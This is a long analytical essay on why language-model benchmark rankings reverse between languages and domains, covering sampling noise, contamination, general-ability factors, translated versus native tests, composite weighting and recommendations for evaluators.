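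*Judging by the Cover* (2026) shows how much a ranking can move when only the sample of questions changes. The researchers removed about two fifths of the 790 items in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because superficial features gave away the answers. The ranking of 14 open-weight models on the remaining 476 items had a rho of 0.915 with their ranking on the full test (bootstrap interval 0.81 to 0.99). Rankings on random sets of 476 items had an average rho of 0.961 and an average tau of 0.91 with the full-test ranking, so about four of the 91 pairs of models swapped order only because the test was shorter. Two separate tests of that length would agree less, since each random set here was compared with a full test that included it.

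Most ranking reversals involve models that are nearly equal. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) kept the models' predictions fixed, changed only the scoring rules, and found 13 reversals in 57 checks, concentrated among statistically tied pairs. The top positions can therefore be the least secure, because the models there are often close together. *AI Cartography* (2026) re-ranked a leaderboard after a statistical adjustment for noise. The new order correlated with the old one (rho = 0.86), and about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed there.

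### Differences between tests besides language

A narrow bootstrap interval does not show that a test's sources were well chosen, because the bootstrap only redraws questions already in the test. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, takes its questions from five sources. Removing one source moved GPT-5-mini from third to eighth, while removing any of three others moved no model by more than one place. The same problem affects English and Chinese exams, which usually come from entirely different sources.

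Using the same games in every language removes much of this problem, but the games still need translated instructions and rules for reading the models' replies. Hakimov and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to translate these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to correct the translations. Native speakers then checked six languages, including Chinese and German but not Slovenian or Croatian. Gemma beats Qwen by 9 points in Croatian but loses by 12 in Slovenian, a closely related language. Differences in training data could explain this, but errors in the translated files seem at least as likely. Hakimov and colleagues attribute near-zero completion rates in a few games to problems with reading the replies.

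### Contamination and rank order

Contamination raises scores, but it reverses the order of two models only if the weaker model's gain exceeds the stronger model's by more than the true gap between them. Gains can differ widely, even across tests for a single model. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after further training on three datasets. The first had 15,000 clean examples, the second had 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the questions from all six tests, and the third had 1.2 million clean examples. These are the resulting scores, in percent. The GPQA scores are calculated from the published averages and the other five scores.

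| Test | 15,000 clean | 10,000 clean plus test questions | 1.2 million clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 50.8 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 41.7 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 21.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 |

The contaminated model beats the one with 1.2 million clean examples on GPQA and Minerva and loses on the other four tests. It won those two because it had seen the questions, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that it had a special talent for science.

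This case was deliberate and extreme, and evidence from released models suggests smaller effects on rank. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared 12 models on mathematics problems and on reworded versions, since a model that had memorized the originals should do worse on the new wording. Only o1-mini dropped noticeably, by 4.0 points with a margin of 3.6, and the drop was no longer significant after a correction for testing 12 models. It would not have changed the model's rank either way. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) cites a related result for a price index built from benchmark scores, where removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Such an index averages many benchmarks, which gives it some protection against contamination that a single Chinese exam lacks.

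Contamination also differs between developers. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* estimated contamination ratios of 0.252 for MedGemma-27B and 0.118 for Llama-3.3-70B on a medical test, and found substantially lower ratios for Qwen3-32B and two Chinese medical models. The accuracy of MedGemma and Llama fell notably on 200 uncontaminated questions. Comparing these models on the full test would therefore favor MedGemma and Llama.

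Developers try to remove test questions before training, but the usual methods work poorly across languages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a set of open-source models, describes a search of their training data for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in questions from the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. The developers removed 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents, but the paper notes that the search cannot find translated or paraphrased questions. An English question translated into Chinese would therefore stay in the data and could raise the model's score on a Chinese version of the test. This matters most for tests like the translations of MMLU, whose English originals have been public for years.

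### Which of the two models is uneven

Qwen accounts for about two thirds of the 28-point swing in the reversal between Qwen and Gemma, when each is compared with the average of all nine models (60.8 in Chinese and 60.3 in German). Qwen falls from 0.9 points above average in Chinese to 17.8 below in German, a change of 18.7 points. Gemma rises from 11.8 below average to 2.4 below, a change of 9.4 points.

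Within this group of models, Qwen is about average in Chinese and weak in German, while Gemma is weak in Chinese and slightly below average in German. The group includes GPT-5.4, which scores about 91 in both languages. A different group would have a different average, so a model is only uneven relative to a particular set of models.

### One general ability or several

Across many models and benchmarks, one dimension accounts for most of the differences in scores. Researchers find it with principal component analysis, which computes the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, or with factor analysis, which separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each.

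The share of the variation that this dimension explains differs between studies. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds about half. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds almost 70%, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and Zhu finds 79% for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds the highest share, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks.

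Part of this dimension is progress over time. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error on this drop included zero. Model size had a similar effect on the correlations between compression rates.

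A dominant general ability is compatible with frequent reversals. If scores on two benchmarks follow a normal distribution with correlation r, the share of model pairs that swap order between them is

arccos(r)/π

The average rank correlation between Zhu's benchmarks is 0.79, which means that about one pair of models in five swaps order between two typical benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, which implies about one pair in four. Some of these swaps are due to chance, and most of them probably involve models of similar strength. A single reversal is weak evidence against a general ability, because many reversals are expected even if that ability is strong.

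The variation left after the main dimension is small but follows a pattern. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component has high weights for computer-use and agent tasks and negative weights for video and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant compared with random data. To test the remainder another way, Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of paid work and tool use from the other benchmarks. Their plain average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically significant with linear methods but disappeared with methods based on decision trees. A single score therefore loses some information, but not much for most purposes.

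These studies name no benchmarks in Chinese, so they do not show whether one general ability extends across languages. The dialogue games allow a more direct comparison. Hakimov and colleagues ranked five models on the English games and compared that ranking with the models' rankings on four well-known English-language evaluations. The first two rows of the table and the last column are calculated from their published scores. The last column leaves out Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, which ranks third of the five on the English games but 91st on Arena, and assumes that it ranks lowest of the five on Arena.

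| Ranking compared with the English games | Kendall's tau, five models | Without Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Same games in Chinese | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Same games in German | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Arena votes | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hakimov and colleagues suggest that their games measure something that existing benchmarks don't. They may be right, but the table is weak evidence for this. With only five models, unrelated rankings would reach a tau of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time. Three of the five models score within 3.4 points of each other on the English games, which is less than one standard error, so their order could easily be due to chance. The four models other than Nemotron score between 79.3 and 83.7 on BrowseComp, so their order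 is also uncertain. Developers also reported these outside scores themselves, under different test conditions.

Across all nine models, tau between the rankings in the English and Chinese games is 0.94, and only GLM-5.2 and Nemotron swap places. Between English and German, tau is 0.67. The nine models differ far more in overall strength than the five do, which raises both figures. For these models, the English ranking matched the Chinese ranking more closely than it matched the German one.

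There is also some evidence of a shared ability inside the models. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated about 4,000 competition mathematics problems into 20 languages. For each of four small models, they trained a simple linear predictor, called a probe, to estimate from the model's internal activity how hard each problem is for people. In Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates had an average rho of 0.82 with the true difficulty when the probe was trained and tested in the same language, and 0.78 when it was tested in another. Probes transferred best between languages about halfway through the network. Those from layers near the end were the most accurate within one language but transferred much less well. The model seems to form an early estimate of difficulty that is largely independent of language and to make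 it more language-specific later. But the same model did much worse on INCLUDE-2.0 in the original languages than in English, so a shared estimate does not guarantee equal performance.

### Experiments that change the training data

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything, and developers can only succeed or fail at raising it. In the "contingent" case, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, but researchers can distinguish them by changing the training for one ability and measuring the others.

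Correlations with training data cannot settle what causes a reversal. English has about 35 trillion words in two large public web collections, roughly nine times as many as Chinese, while Irish and Maltese have fewer than 2 billion each. Hakimov and colleagues found that the scores of open-weight models rise with the amount of text in a language (rho = 0.72), but found almost no correlation for the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.03 and 0.06). Richer countries also produce more text and attract more investment, so the amount of text may be a proxy for other factors. The public collections also differ from the mixtures that developers actually train on. Chinese is the best language for Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2 but only the tenth best for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although all three come from Chinese developers.

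The experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is better evidence, because the researchers changed only the further training. Going from 15,000 to 1.2 million clean examples raised the score on AIME 2025 by 38 points, on GPQA by 9 and on Minerva by 3.5. Every score rose, as we would expect from a general ability, but by very different amounts. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the exact gain is uncertain, though luck is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

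The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had done the reverse, removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%. The drop shows that a developer can weaken one skill on purpose. But the model kept about five sixths of its gain over its predecessor, so most of its hacking ability must have come from elsewhere, such as general programming skill or related material that the filter missed. A mixture of the two explanations fits this result better than either alone. Scores on unrelated tests, with and without the removed material, would show how far the loss extended beyond hacking.

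On OJBench, the language of the training examples seemed to cause part of the difference in performance between Python and C++. The closest equivalent for human languages is continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished base model on more text in one language. Munin-7B-alpha beat a much larger Mistral model on Danish news but not on Python. Extra Danish text should produce this pattern, but the two models also differ in other ways. Comparing Munin with Mistral-7B, the model it was built from, on both Danish and Python would better isolate the effect of the extra training.

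The same design would work for Chinese. A developer could train two copies of one base model for the same number of tokens, one on extra Chinese text and one on extra English, and test both in both languages. If the Chinese-trained copy scored higher in Chinese and lower in English than the other copy, that would show that the share of Chinese in the training data can cause reversals. If both copies improved about equally in both languages, a reversal between model families like Qwen and Llama would need another explanation, such as the tokenizer or post-training.

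## How evaluators should report results by language and domain

Readers can find a rank reversal between English and Chinese only if someone publishes separate scores for the two languages. Some developers do, but others publish one average for all languages other than English, and widely quoted indexes combine all their tests into a single number.

### What developers and testers publish now

In the model card for its V4 base models, DeepSeek reports two Chinese exams (C-Eval and CMMLU) separately from its English exams and two multilingual tests. But the Chinese exams have become too easy to distinguish the models, so reporting them separately helps little. V4-Pro leads V4-Flash by 5.2 points on the English exam MMLU-Pro, but by only 1.0 on C-Eval and 0.4 on CMMLU, where every score lies between 88.9 and 93.1.

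Google's figures for Gemma 4 are less informative. The model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists a score of 85.2% for the 31-billion-parameter version on MMLU-Pro, which is in English. A copy of the benchmark table on cheatsheets.zip also lists 88.4% on MMMLU, the translated version of MMLU. According to NVIDIA, Gemma 4's training data cover more than 140 languages.

Anthropic, a closed laboratory, warns in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that output quality varies by language. The card devotes about two of its 210 pages to multilingual performance, with results on Global MMLU and on MILU, a test in Indian languages. It covers SWE-bench Multilingual, a programming test, elsewhere. Figures for competing models mostly come from their developers, who may have used different settings.

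According to a reader's summary on the forum Hacker News, the June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports multilingual scores of 93.2% on Global MMLU, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE. An average this high can still hide a very low score in one language. If the 93.2% covers all 42 languages of Global MMLU, the model could score 60% in one of them while averaging 94.0% in the other 41.

Averages in different reports can also mean different things. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou et al., 2025) surveyed the tests that developers of open multilingual models use. Some developers did not state which of a benchmark's languages they had tested, and few tested every language their model supports. Developers also scored one translation benchmark with different measures and used different numbers of worked examples on a mathematics test.

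Independent indexes test every model in the same way, but they combine the results into one score. The news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a composite of nine evaluations. When Claude Opus 5 came out, it scored 61, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. A slightly different choice of evaluations could easily have changed that order.

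In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. CAISI ran V4 itself and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. Its tests included GPQA Diamond (science questions in English), SWE-bench Verified (bugs in Python projects), and PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges). None of these four tests Chinese, so the eight-month estimate doesn't measure the gap for someone who writes in Chinese. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4-Pro trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17.7 points on English factual questions and by 1.5 on Chinese ones, though the Chinese questions are also easier.

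### The weights inside a single score

Any average of several test scores gives each test a weight. Suppose model A scores 80 in English, 60 in Chinese and 70 in code, and model B scores 74, 72 and 68.

| Weights (English, Chinese, code) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 66.0 | 71.6 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 70.0 | 70.0 |

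If English has weight w, and Chinese and code split the rest equally, A's total is 65 + 15w and B's is 70 + 4w. A leads when 11w exceeds 5, which means English has more than about 45% of the weight. Both rankings follow correctly from the same scores, but they apply to users who use English to different extents.

Evaluators often set weights unintentionally, for example by including five tests of science and one of fiction in an index. Kreutzer and colleagues show how the choice of languages affects a leaderboard of 21 European languages. They ranked five base models by their average score on MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, first across all the languages and then across each of three groups of languages, divided by number of native speakers.

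| Model | All 21 languages | Over 50 million speakers | 10 to 50 million | Under 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-7B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Qwen2-7B ranks first overall in every group, but Mixtral beats it on MMLU in all of them. The overall order would mislead a buyer who needs factual knowledge in German, or one who needs Mistral-Nemo or Mixtral for Estonian.

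A formula for combining results can also give some languages more weight without making this obvious. *The Right Byte First* (2026), a study of how text encoding affects models in 17 languages, adds up its measurements over all languages before dividing one total by another. Languages with large measurements therefore count for more, and the paper notes that the result differs from a plain average over languages. It also recalculates the result 17 times, leaving out one language each time. One effect stays positive throughout but ranges from 0.0091 without Thai to 0.0232 without Punjabi, so its size depends heavily on which languages are included. Leaderboards could use the same check, since it needs no new data.

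Evaluators should therefore state their weights and the reason for them, and publish the scores behind the average so that readers can apply their own. For models ranked next to each other, they could also give the weight at which the order flips, as with the 45% above. Any weights are arbitrary, including equal ones, and a developer could pick those that favour its own model, but readers can undo weights that are public. If a model is missing scores, a blank is better than an average over the tests that finished, which would give that model different weights from the rest. *DeepSeek-V4* has blank entries for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their online services were too busy to respond.

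### Intervals, worst languages and ties

A table with one row per language and one column per domain shows most ranking reversals directly, but it splits the test into small samples. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in which models send customer messages in twelve languages to the right department, has a protocol that makes the resulting uncertainty explicit. Evaluators report accuracy with a Wilson interval, the average over languages and the result for the worst language. They compare two models with a paired test and state how many comparisons they made.

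A Wilson interval is the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the observed result. It works better than the usual formula when there are few items or the score is close to 100%. PolyRoute has about 27 items per language. A model that gets 22 of 27 right scores 81%, with a Wilson interval from 63% to 92%. If it gets all 27 right, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the score were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 88% to 100%.

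A model's score in its worst language is useful to anyone who must serve all twelve, but with so few items it is biased downward. If the model's true accuracy were 80% in every language, its lowest score would still average about 67% by chance, and the gap between its highest and lowest scores would average about 25 points.

*MMed-Bench-IR* (2026), a test of medical text search in several languages, reports a bootstrap interval for the gap between the best and worst languages. It resamples the queries 2,000 times and identifies the best and worst languages again each time, so the interval includes the uncertainty about which languages they are. This is better than reporting the gap alone, but it does not remove the bias. The gap between a highest and a lowest score can never be negative, so an interval above zero does not prove that the model performs unevenly across languages.

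Evaluators should also state what their error bars cover. *MARCA* (2026), a test of web search, gives results by language for 14 models, with the standard deviation over repeated runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this reached 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of that model's score. Because repeated runs use the same questions, they show how much a model's score varies between runs but not how much it would change with other questions, which is often the larger uncertainty for a small test.

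The main drawback of such tables is the number of questions they need. To measure an accuracy near 80% to within 3 points, an evaluator needs about 680 questions per language, or about 8,200 for twelve languages. Multiple-choice questions are cheap to run but expensive to write. Agent tasks cost more. Claude Opus 5 averaged $2.03 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, and at that price one run of 8,200 tasks would cost almost $17,000. Splitting each language into five domains, with the same precision in each, would multiply the number of tasks and the cost by five.

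Most of the multilingual writing benchmarks surveyed by Kreutzer and colleagues have fewer than 500 prompts per language. In one experiment, they used GPT-4o to compare answers from Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages. Aya's lead, meaning the share of prompts it won minus the share it lost, averaged 49 points but ranged from −21 in English to 93 in Hebrew. Even 300 Chinese prompts were too few to establish a winner, although a few Hebrew prompts were enough. Without ties, a lead must exceed about 11 points to be statistically significant with 300 prompts, or about 5 points with 1,500. Evaluators with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on the languages where the models are close.

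The averages in that comparison also hid a difference between domains. Qwen2.5-7B won on long prompts and on mathematics, machine learning and puzzles, while Aya won on short prompts and in every other category. Evaluators can look for such patterns even in small samples if they label any they find as tentative. For example, the plan for *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a test of translation into the Namibian languages Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, bases the main score on 180 sentences per language. Scores for particular grammatical phenomena come from about nine sentences each, and the leaderboard will flag them as small samples. According to the plan, leads of less than about 3 points on the benchmark's main measure are often indistinguishable from chance.

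Leaderboards should show leads that are not statistically significant as ties. Shared ranks can't always represent these ties, because model A may be level with B, and B with C, while A is clearly ahead of C. Giving each model a range of ranks, such as "first to third", avoids the problem. But with enough questions, even a tiny lead becomes statistically significant, and Kreutzer and colleagues advise evaluators to consider whether anyone would notice the difference.

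### Native questions, translations and translators

Most multilingual scores in model reports come from translated English tests. Whether that matters depends on what the test is meant to predict. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models on MMLU, machine-translated into five Nordic and Baltic languages, and on tests originally written in those languages. The table gives Kendall's tau between the native and translated rankings. The last column shows whether the translated score helped predict the native score after accounting for the model's size and its score on a reading test in the same language.

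| Native test | Tau | Translation adds information |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | Clearly |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | Clearly |
| Lithuanian questions from INCLUDE | 0.87 | Clearly |
| Quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster | 0.85 | Clearly |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | Weak evidence |
| Estonian questions from INCLUDE | 0.72 | Weak evidence |
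| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | No evidence |

A tau of 0.89 means that about 5% of model pairs swap order, and a tau of 0.51 means about 25%. Translated MMLU is a good substitute for Swedish exams, which cover many of the same subjects, but a poor one for facts about Sweden. The Swedish facts test is also the only one in which models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so its low tau may partly reflect the format. Tau alone is not enough to judge a substitute. The 29 models in the Danish comparison range from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, so differences in size could produce much of the 0.82 even if the translation is a poor measure of Danish civic knowledge.

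Thellmann and colleagues classed most of the Norwegian quiz questions as culturally sensitive, yet the translated test still helped to predict scores on the quiz. Within translated MMLU, the models ranked almost identically on culturally sensitive questions and on the rest, with a tau between 0.91 and 0.94. This supports the suspicion that the larger rank changes in Global MMLU came partly from small samples and a different mix of subjects.

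The best design is to ask the same native questions in the original and in translation, as INCLUDE-2.0 does, but it also takes the most work, because somebody has to find local questions and small languages have few. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has only 224 questions, which may be why the interval for its tau is wide, from 0.58 to 0.83. Where native questions do not exist, a translated exam is a reasonable guide to school knowledge, provided the evaluator labels it as translated.

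Evaluators should also name the translator. Kreutzer and colleagues took 250 human-written prompts in each of five languages, including Chinese, translated them into another language and back, and measured how this changed Aya Expanse 8B's lead over Gemma 2 9B. Aya led by 18 points on the original prompts.

| Translator | Translation quality (0 to 100) | Change in Aya's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
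| Google Translate | 93.65 | +2 |
| Command A | 92.80 | +5 |
| NLLB | 90.03 | +6 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.57 | +14 |

Aya gained most from the prompts translated by a larger model from its own family, even though NLLB's translations were slightly worse. A model may handle text from its own family more easily, as Llama may do on the code in NextCoder. The evidence is mixed, though. Command A comes from the same company as Aya but changed the lead by only 5 points, and many of the changes for individual languages were not significant.

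Reports often omit the source, date and author of test text. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro*, a page for software developers, lists the collection, labelling and properties of the model's testing data as "Undisclosed", and NVIDIA's page for Gemma 4 has the same entries. A description would take only a sentence or two. Developers can describe a private test without publishing its questions, which avoids their reasonable concern about contamination.

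### Instructions, reference answers and token counts

Rewording the instruction can change a ranking even when the language and domain stay the same. Kreutzer and colleagues gave three models the German questions from the first version of INCLUDE with three versions of the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B came first with one version, last with another, and tied for first with Gemma 2 9B with the third. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 139 questions, which would put Llama's best and worst scores only four questions apart. That is too few questions to rank the three models, but a leaderboard that used one instruction and reported no confidence interval would have ranked them anyway.

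Kreutzer and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish exact prompts, code and model outputs. In machine translation, different programs used to calculate BLEU, a popular quality measure, differently. Researchers largely solved this problem with SacreBLEU, a standard tool that adds a code to each score to record all the settings. DeepSeek describes many of its settings, including a longer instruction for mathematics that it used only with V4-Pro at maximum effort. Readers can therefore see that V4-Pro's mathematics scores include some help from the prompt.

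When a test has reference answers, evaluators can check how much the score depends on who wrote them. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) recommends swapping one reference for another while keeping the models' outputs fixed, then publishing how much the scores and the gap between models change. A model's lead is more reliable if it holds with both references. The paper also recommends reporting how well annotators agree in each language, since agreement varied by 16 points across the six languages it studied. Evaluators can do all of this without new annotation if they have kept each annotator's answers, but many release only the combined answers.

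Kreutzer and colleagues compared four AI judges with human votes in 18 languages. No judge was best in more than six of the languages, and all four had low agreement with human votes. An evaluator who uses one judge for every language should at least report its agreement with human votes in each language.

Evaluators should report bits per byte beside scores per token, since the tokenizer can dominate per-token scores but has little effect on bits per byte. This takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator already has the text and needs only its length in bytes. Tokenizers can also affect tests of agents that limit tokens. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on the two other agent tests. Unless the weighting corrects for it, a model whose tokens hold 6% more text can process 6% more text within the same limit.

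### Translation quality as a cheaper test

Fewer than 30 of about 7,000 languages have comprehensive benchmarks that do not rely on machine translation, according to Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*. Collections of professionally translated sentences cover about 200 languages, so the researchers examined whether a model's skill at translating from English predicts its other abilities in a language.

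The researchers ran 14 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on three translation collections and nine multilingual benchmarks. They used seven automatic measures to compare each translation with a human one. For each model, they then checked whether the languages with better translations also had higher benchmark scores. They report Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, as a typical case. The best measure, xCOMET, had a median correlation of 0.91 with benchmark scores, and the older BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, had 0.79.

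The strength of the relationship depended on the benchmark. These are the medians for Phi-4 over all translation measures and collections.

| Benchmark | Median correlation with translation quality |
|---|---|
| AfriMMLU (exam questions in African languages) | 0.92 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 0.87 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 0.83 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 0.72 |
| INCLUDE (local exam questions) | 0.62 |

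A correlation of 0.62 means that translation quality accounts for about 38% of the variation between languages. INCLUDE is the only test here made up of local exams, and a model can translate well into a language without knowing the country's driving rules.

Some of the higher correlations may overstate how well the method works. The multilingual version of HellaSwag is machine-translated, so its questions are probably worst in the languages that are hard to translate into. A model would then score badly in those languages even if it understood them. Belebele's passages come from FLORES-200, one of the three translation collections. Its correlation with BLEU was between 0.86 and 0.89 on FLORES-200 and NTREX, but only 0.69 on the third collection, WMT24++. Some correlations rest on only three languages, and with three points a correlation above 0.9 occurs by chance about one time in seven.

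The more important limit is that each correlation is across languages for one model. Phi-4's correlation, for example, shows that it does worse on exams in the languages it translates badly, which helps a developer find the model's weak languages. It does not show that a model that translates into Chinese better than another also answers Chinese questions better. The round-trip study by Skorobogat and colleagues did compare models, but only six. Issaka and colleagues have the scores to calculate the correlation across their 14 models within each language, which would show whether translation quality can also be used to rank models.

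One proposal is to use translation as a first screen, followed by proper tests where it reveals a problem or where the use is specialised. This is sensible because a developer could check 200 languages with one set of sentences and spend the money for native tests on the twenty that look worst. But the automatic measures of translation quality are trained on human ratings, which are scarce in small languages, so the screen is least reliable where it is most needed.

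### Buyers who want one number

There is some reason to report a single score. Buyers often have to choose one model and may not have time to read a table of twelve languages and five domains. In Zhu's data, a plain average also predicted most of the variation in scores on other tests, so an average is a good way to discard weak models.

Choosing among strong models by their index score alone is a poor method, because the scores may differ only slightly while the costs differ more. The three leaders on the Artificial Analysis index were within 2 points of each other, but their average cost per task ranged from $1.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $2.75 for Claude Fable 5.

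Buyers can still get a single score if they supply the weights. For a company whose use is 70% Chinese messages, 10% English messages and 20% code, model A in the earlier example would score 64.0 and model B 71.4. A leaderboard can let readers set the weights with sliders on its web page, and use stated default weights for those who don't. Portfolios and robust lotteries suit a provider that can offer several models, but most buyers want one.

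Weighting languages by current use can prolong poor service. If a service works badly in Vietnamese, few Vietnamese speakers will use it, and Vietnamese will get a low weight in the next choice of model. Publishing the lowest language score and its interval beside the weighted average shows poor results that the average can hide.

### What developers can change

Developers can narrow gaps between languages through the training data, the tokenizer and post-training, though few published experiments isolate the effect of one of these. The best evidence is for training data. Models that learned from C++ solutions kept their skill in C++, and a model with extra Danish training beat a larger related model on Danish news. A tokenizer with longer Chinese tokens reduces the compute needed to process Chinese, but it may or may not improve prediction, and developers have to choose it before training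 the base model.

A model designed for many languages can write well in them and still trail on tests of knowledge. Cohere designed Aya Expanse for 23 languages, and GPT-4o preferred the 8-billion-parameter version to Qwen2.5-7B in most of them. On the exams in INCLUDE-2.0, however, the 32-billion-parameter version trailed Qwen 3-32B by more than 10 points in the original languages. Writing pleasant answers in a language and knowing facts in it are different skills, and the developer's choice of training data can favour one of them. Some of the contrast may also come from the difference in Qwen generations between the two comparisons.

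General improvement can also raise multilingual scores without any special effort. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, the MMLU-Pro score rose from 67.6% to 85.2% and the MMMLU score from 70.7% to 88.4%, gains of almost 18 points each. The Gemma 3 figures come from runs without extended reasoning, so some of each gain probably comes from reasoning alone.

Post-training gives developers the most direct control. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, for areas such as mathematics and programming, and then combined their skills in one model. That model, the student, writes its own answers, and training moves the probabilities it gives to each token closer to those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek minimises

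total loss = Σ wᵢ × (difference between the student and specialist i)

The weight wᵢ typically reflects the specialist's importance. A developer therefore sets weights during training much as an evaluator does in an index, and could add a specialist in Chinese writing or give an existing one more weight. Training two students with different weights and testing both in every language would show how much the choice of weights can change a model's rank.

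Outsiders cannot run that experiment, but more disclosure would help them. Under the PolyRoute protocol, anyone who submits a fine-tuned model declares how much of its training data is in each of the twelve languages. If the developers of Qwen, Gemma and Llama published the same figures for post-training, researchers could check whether each family rises in the rankings for the languages with more examples.
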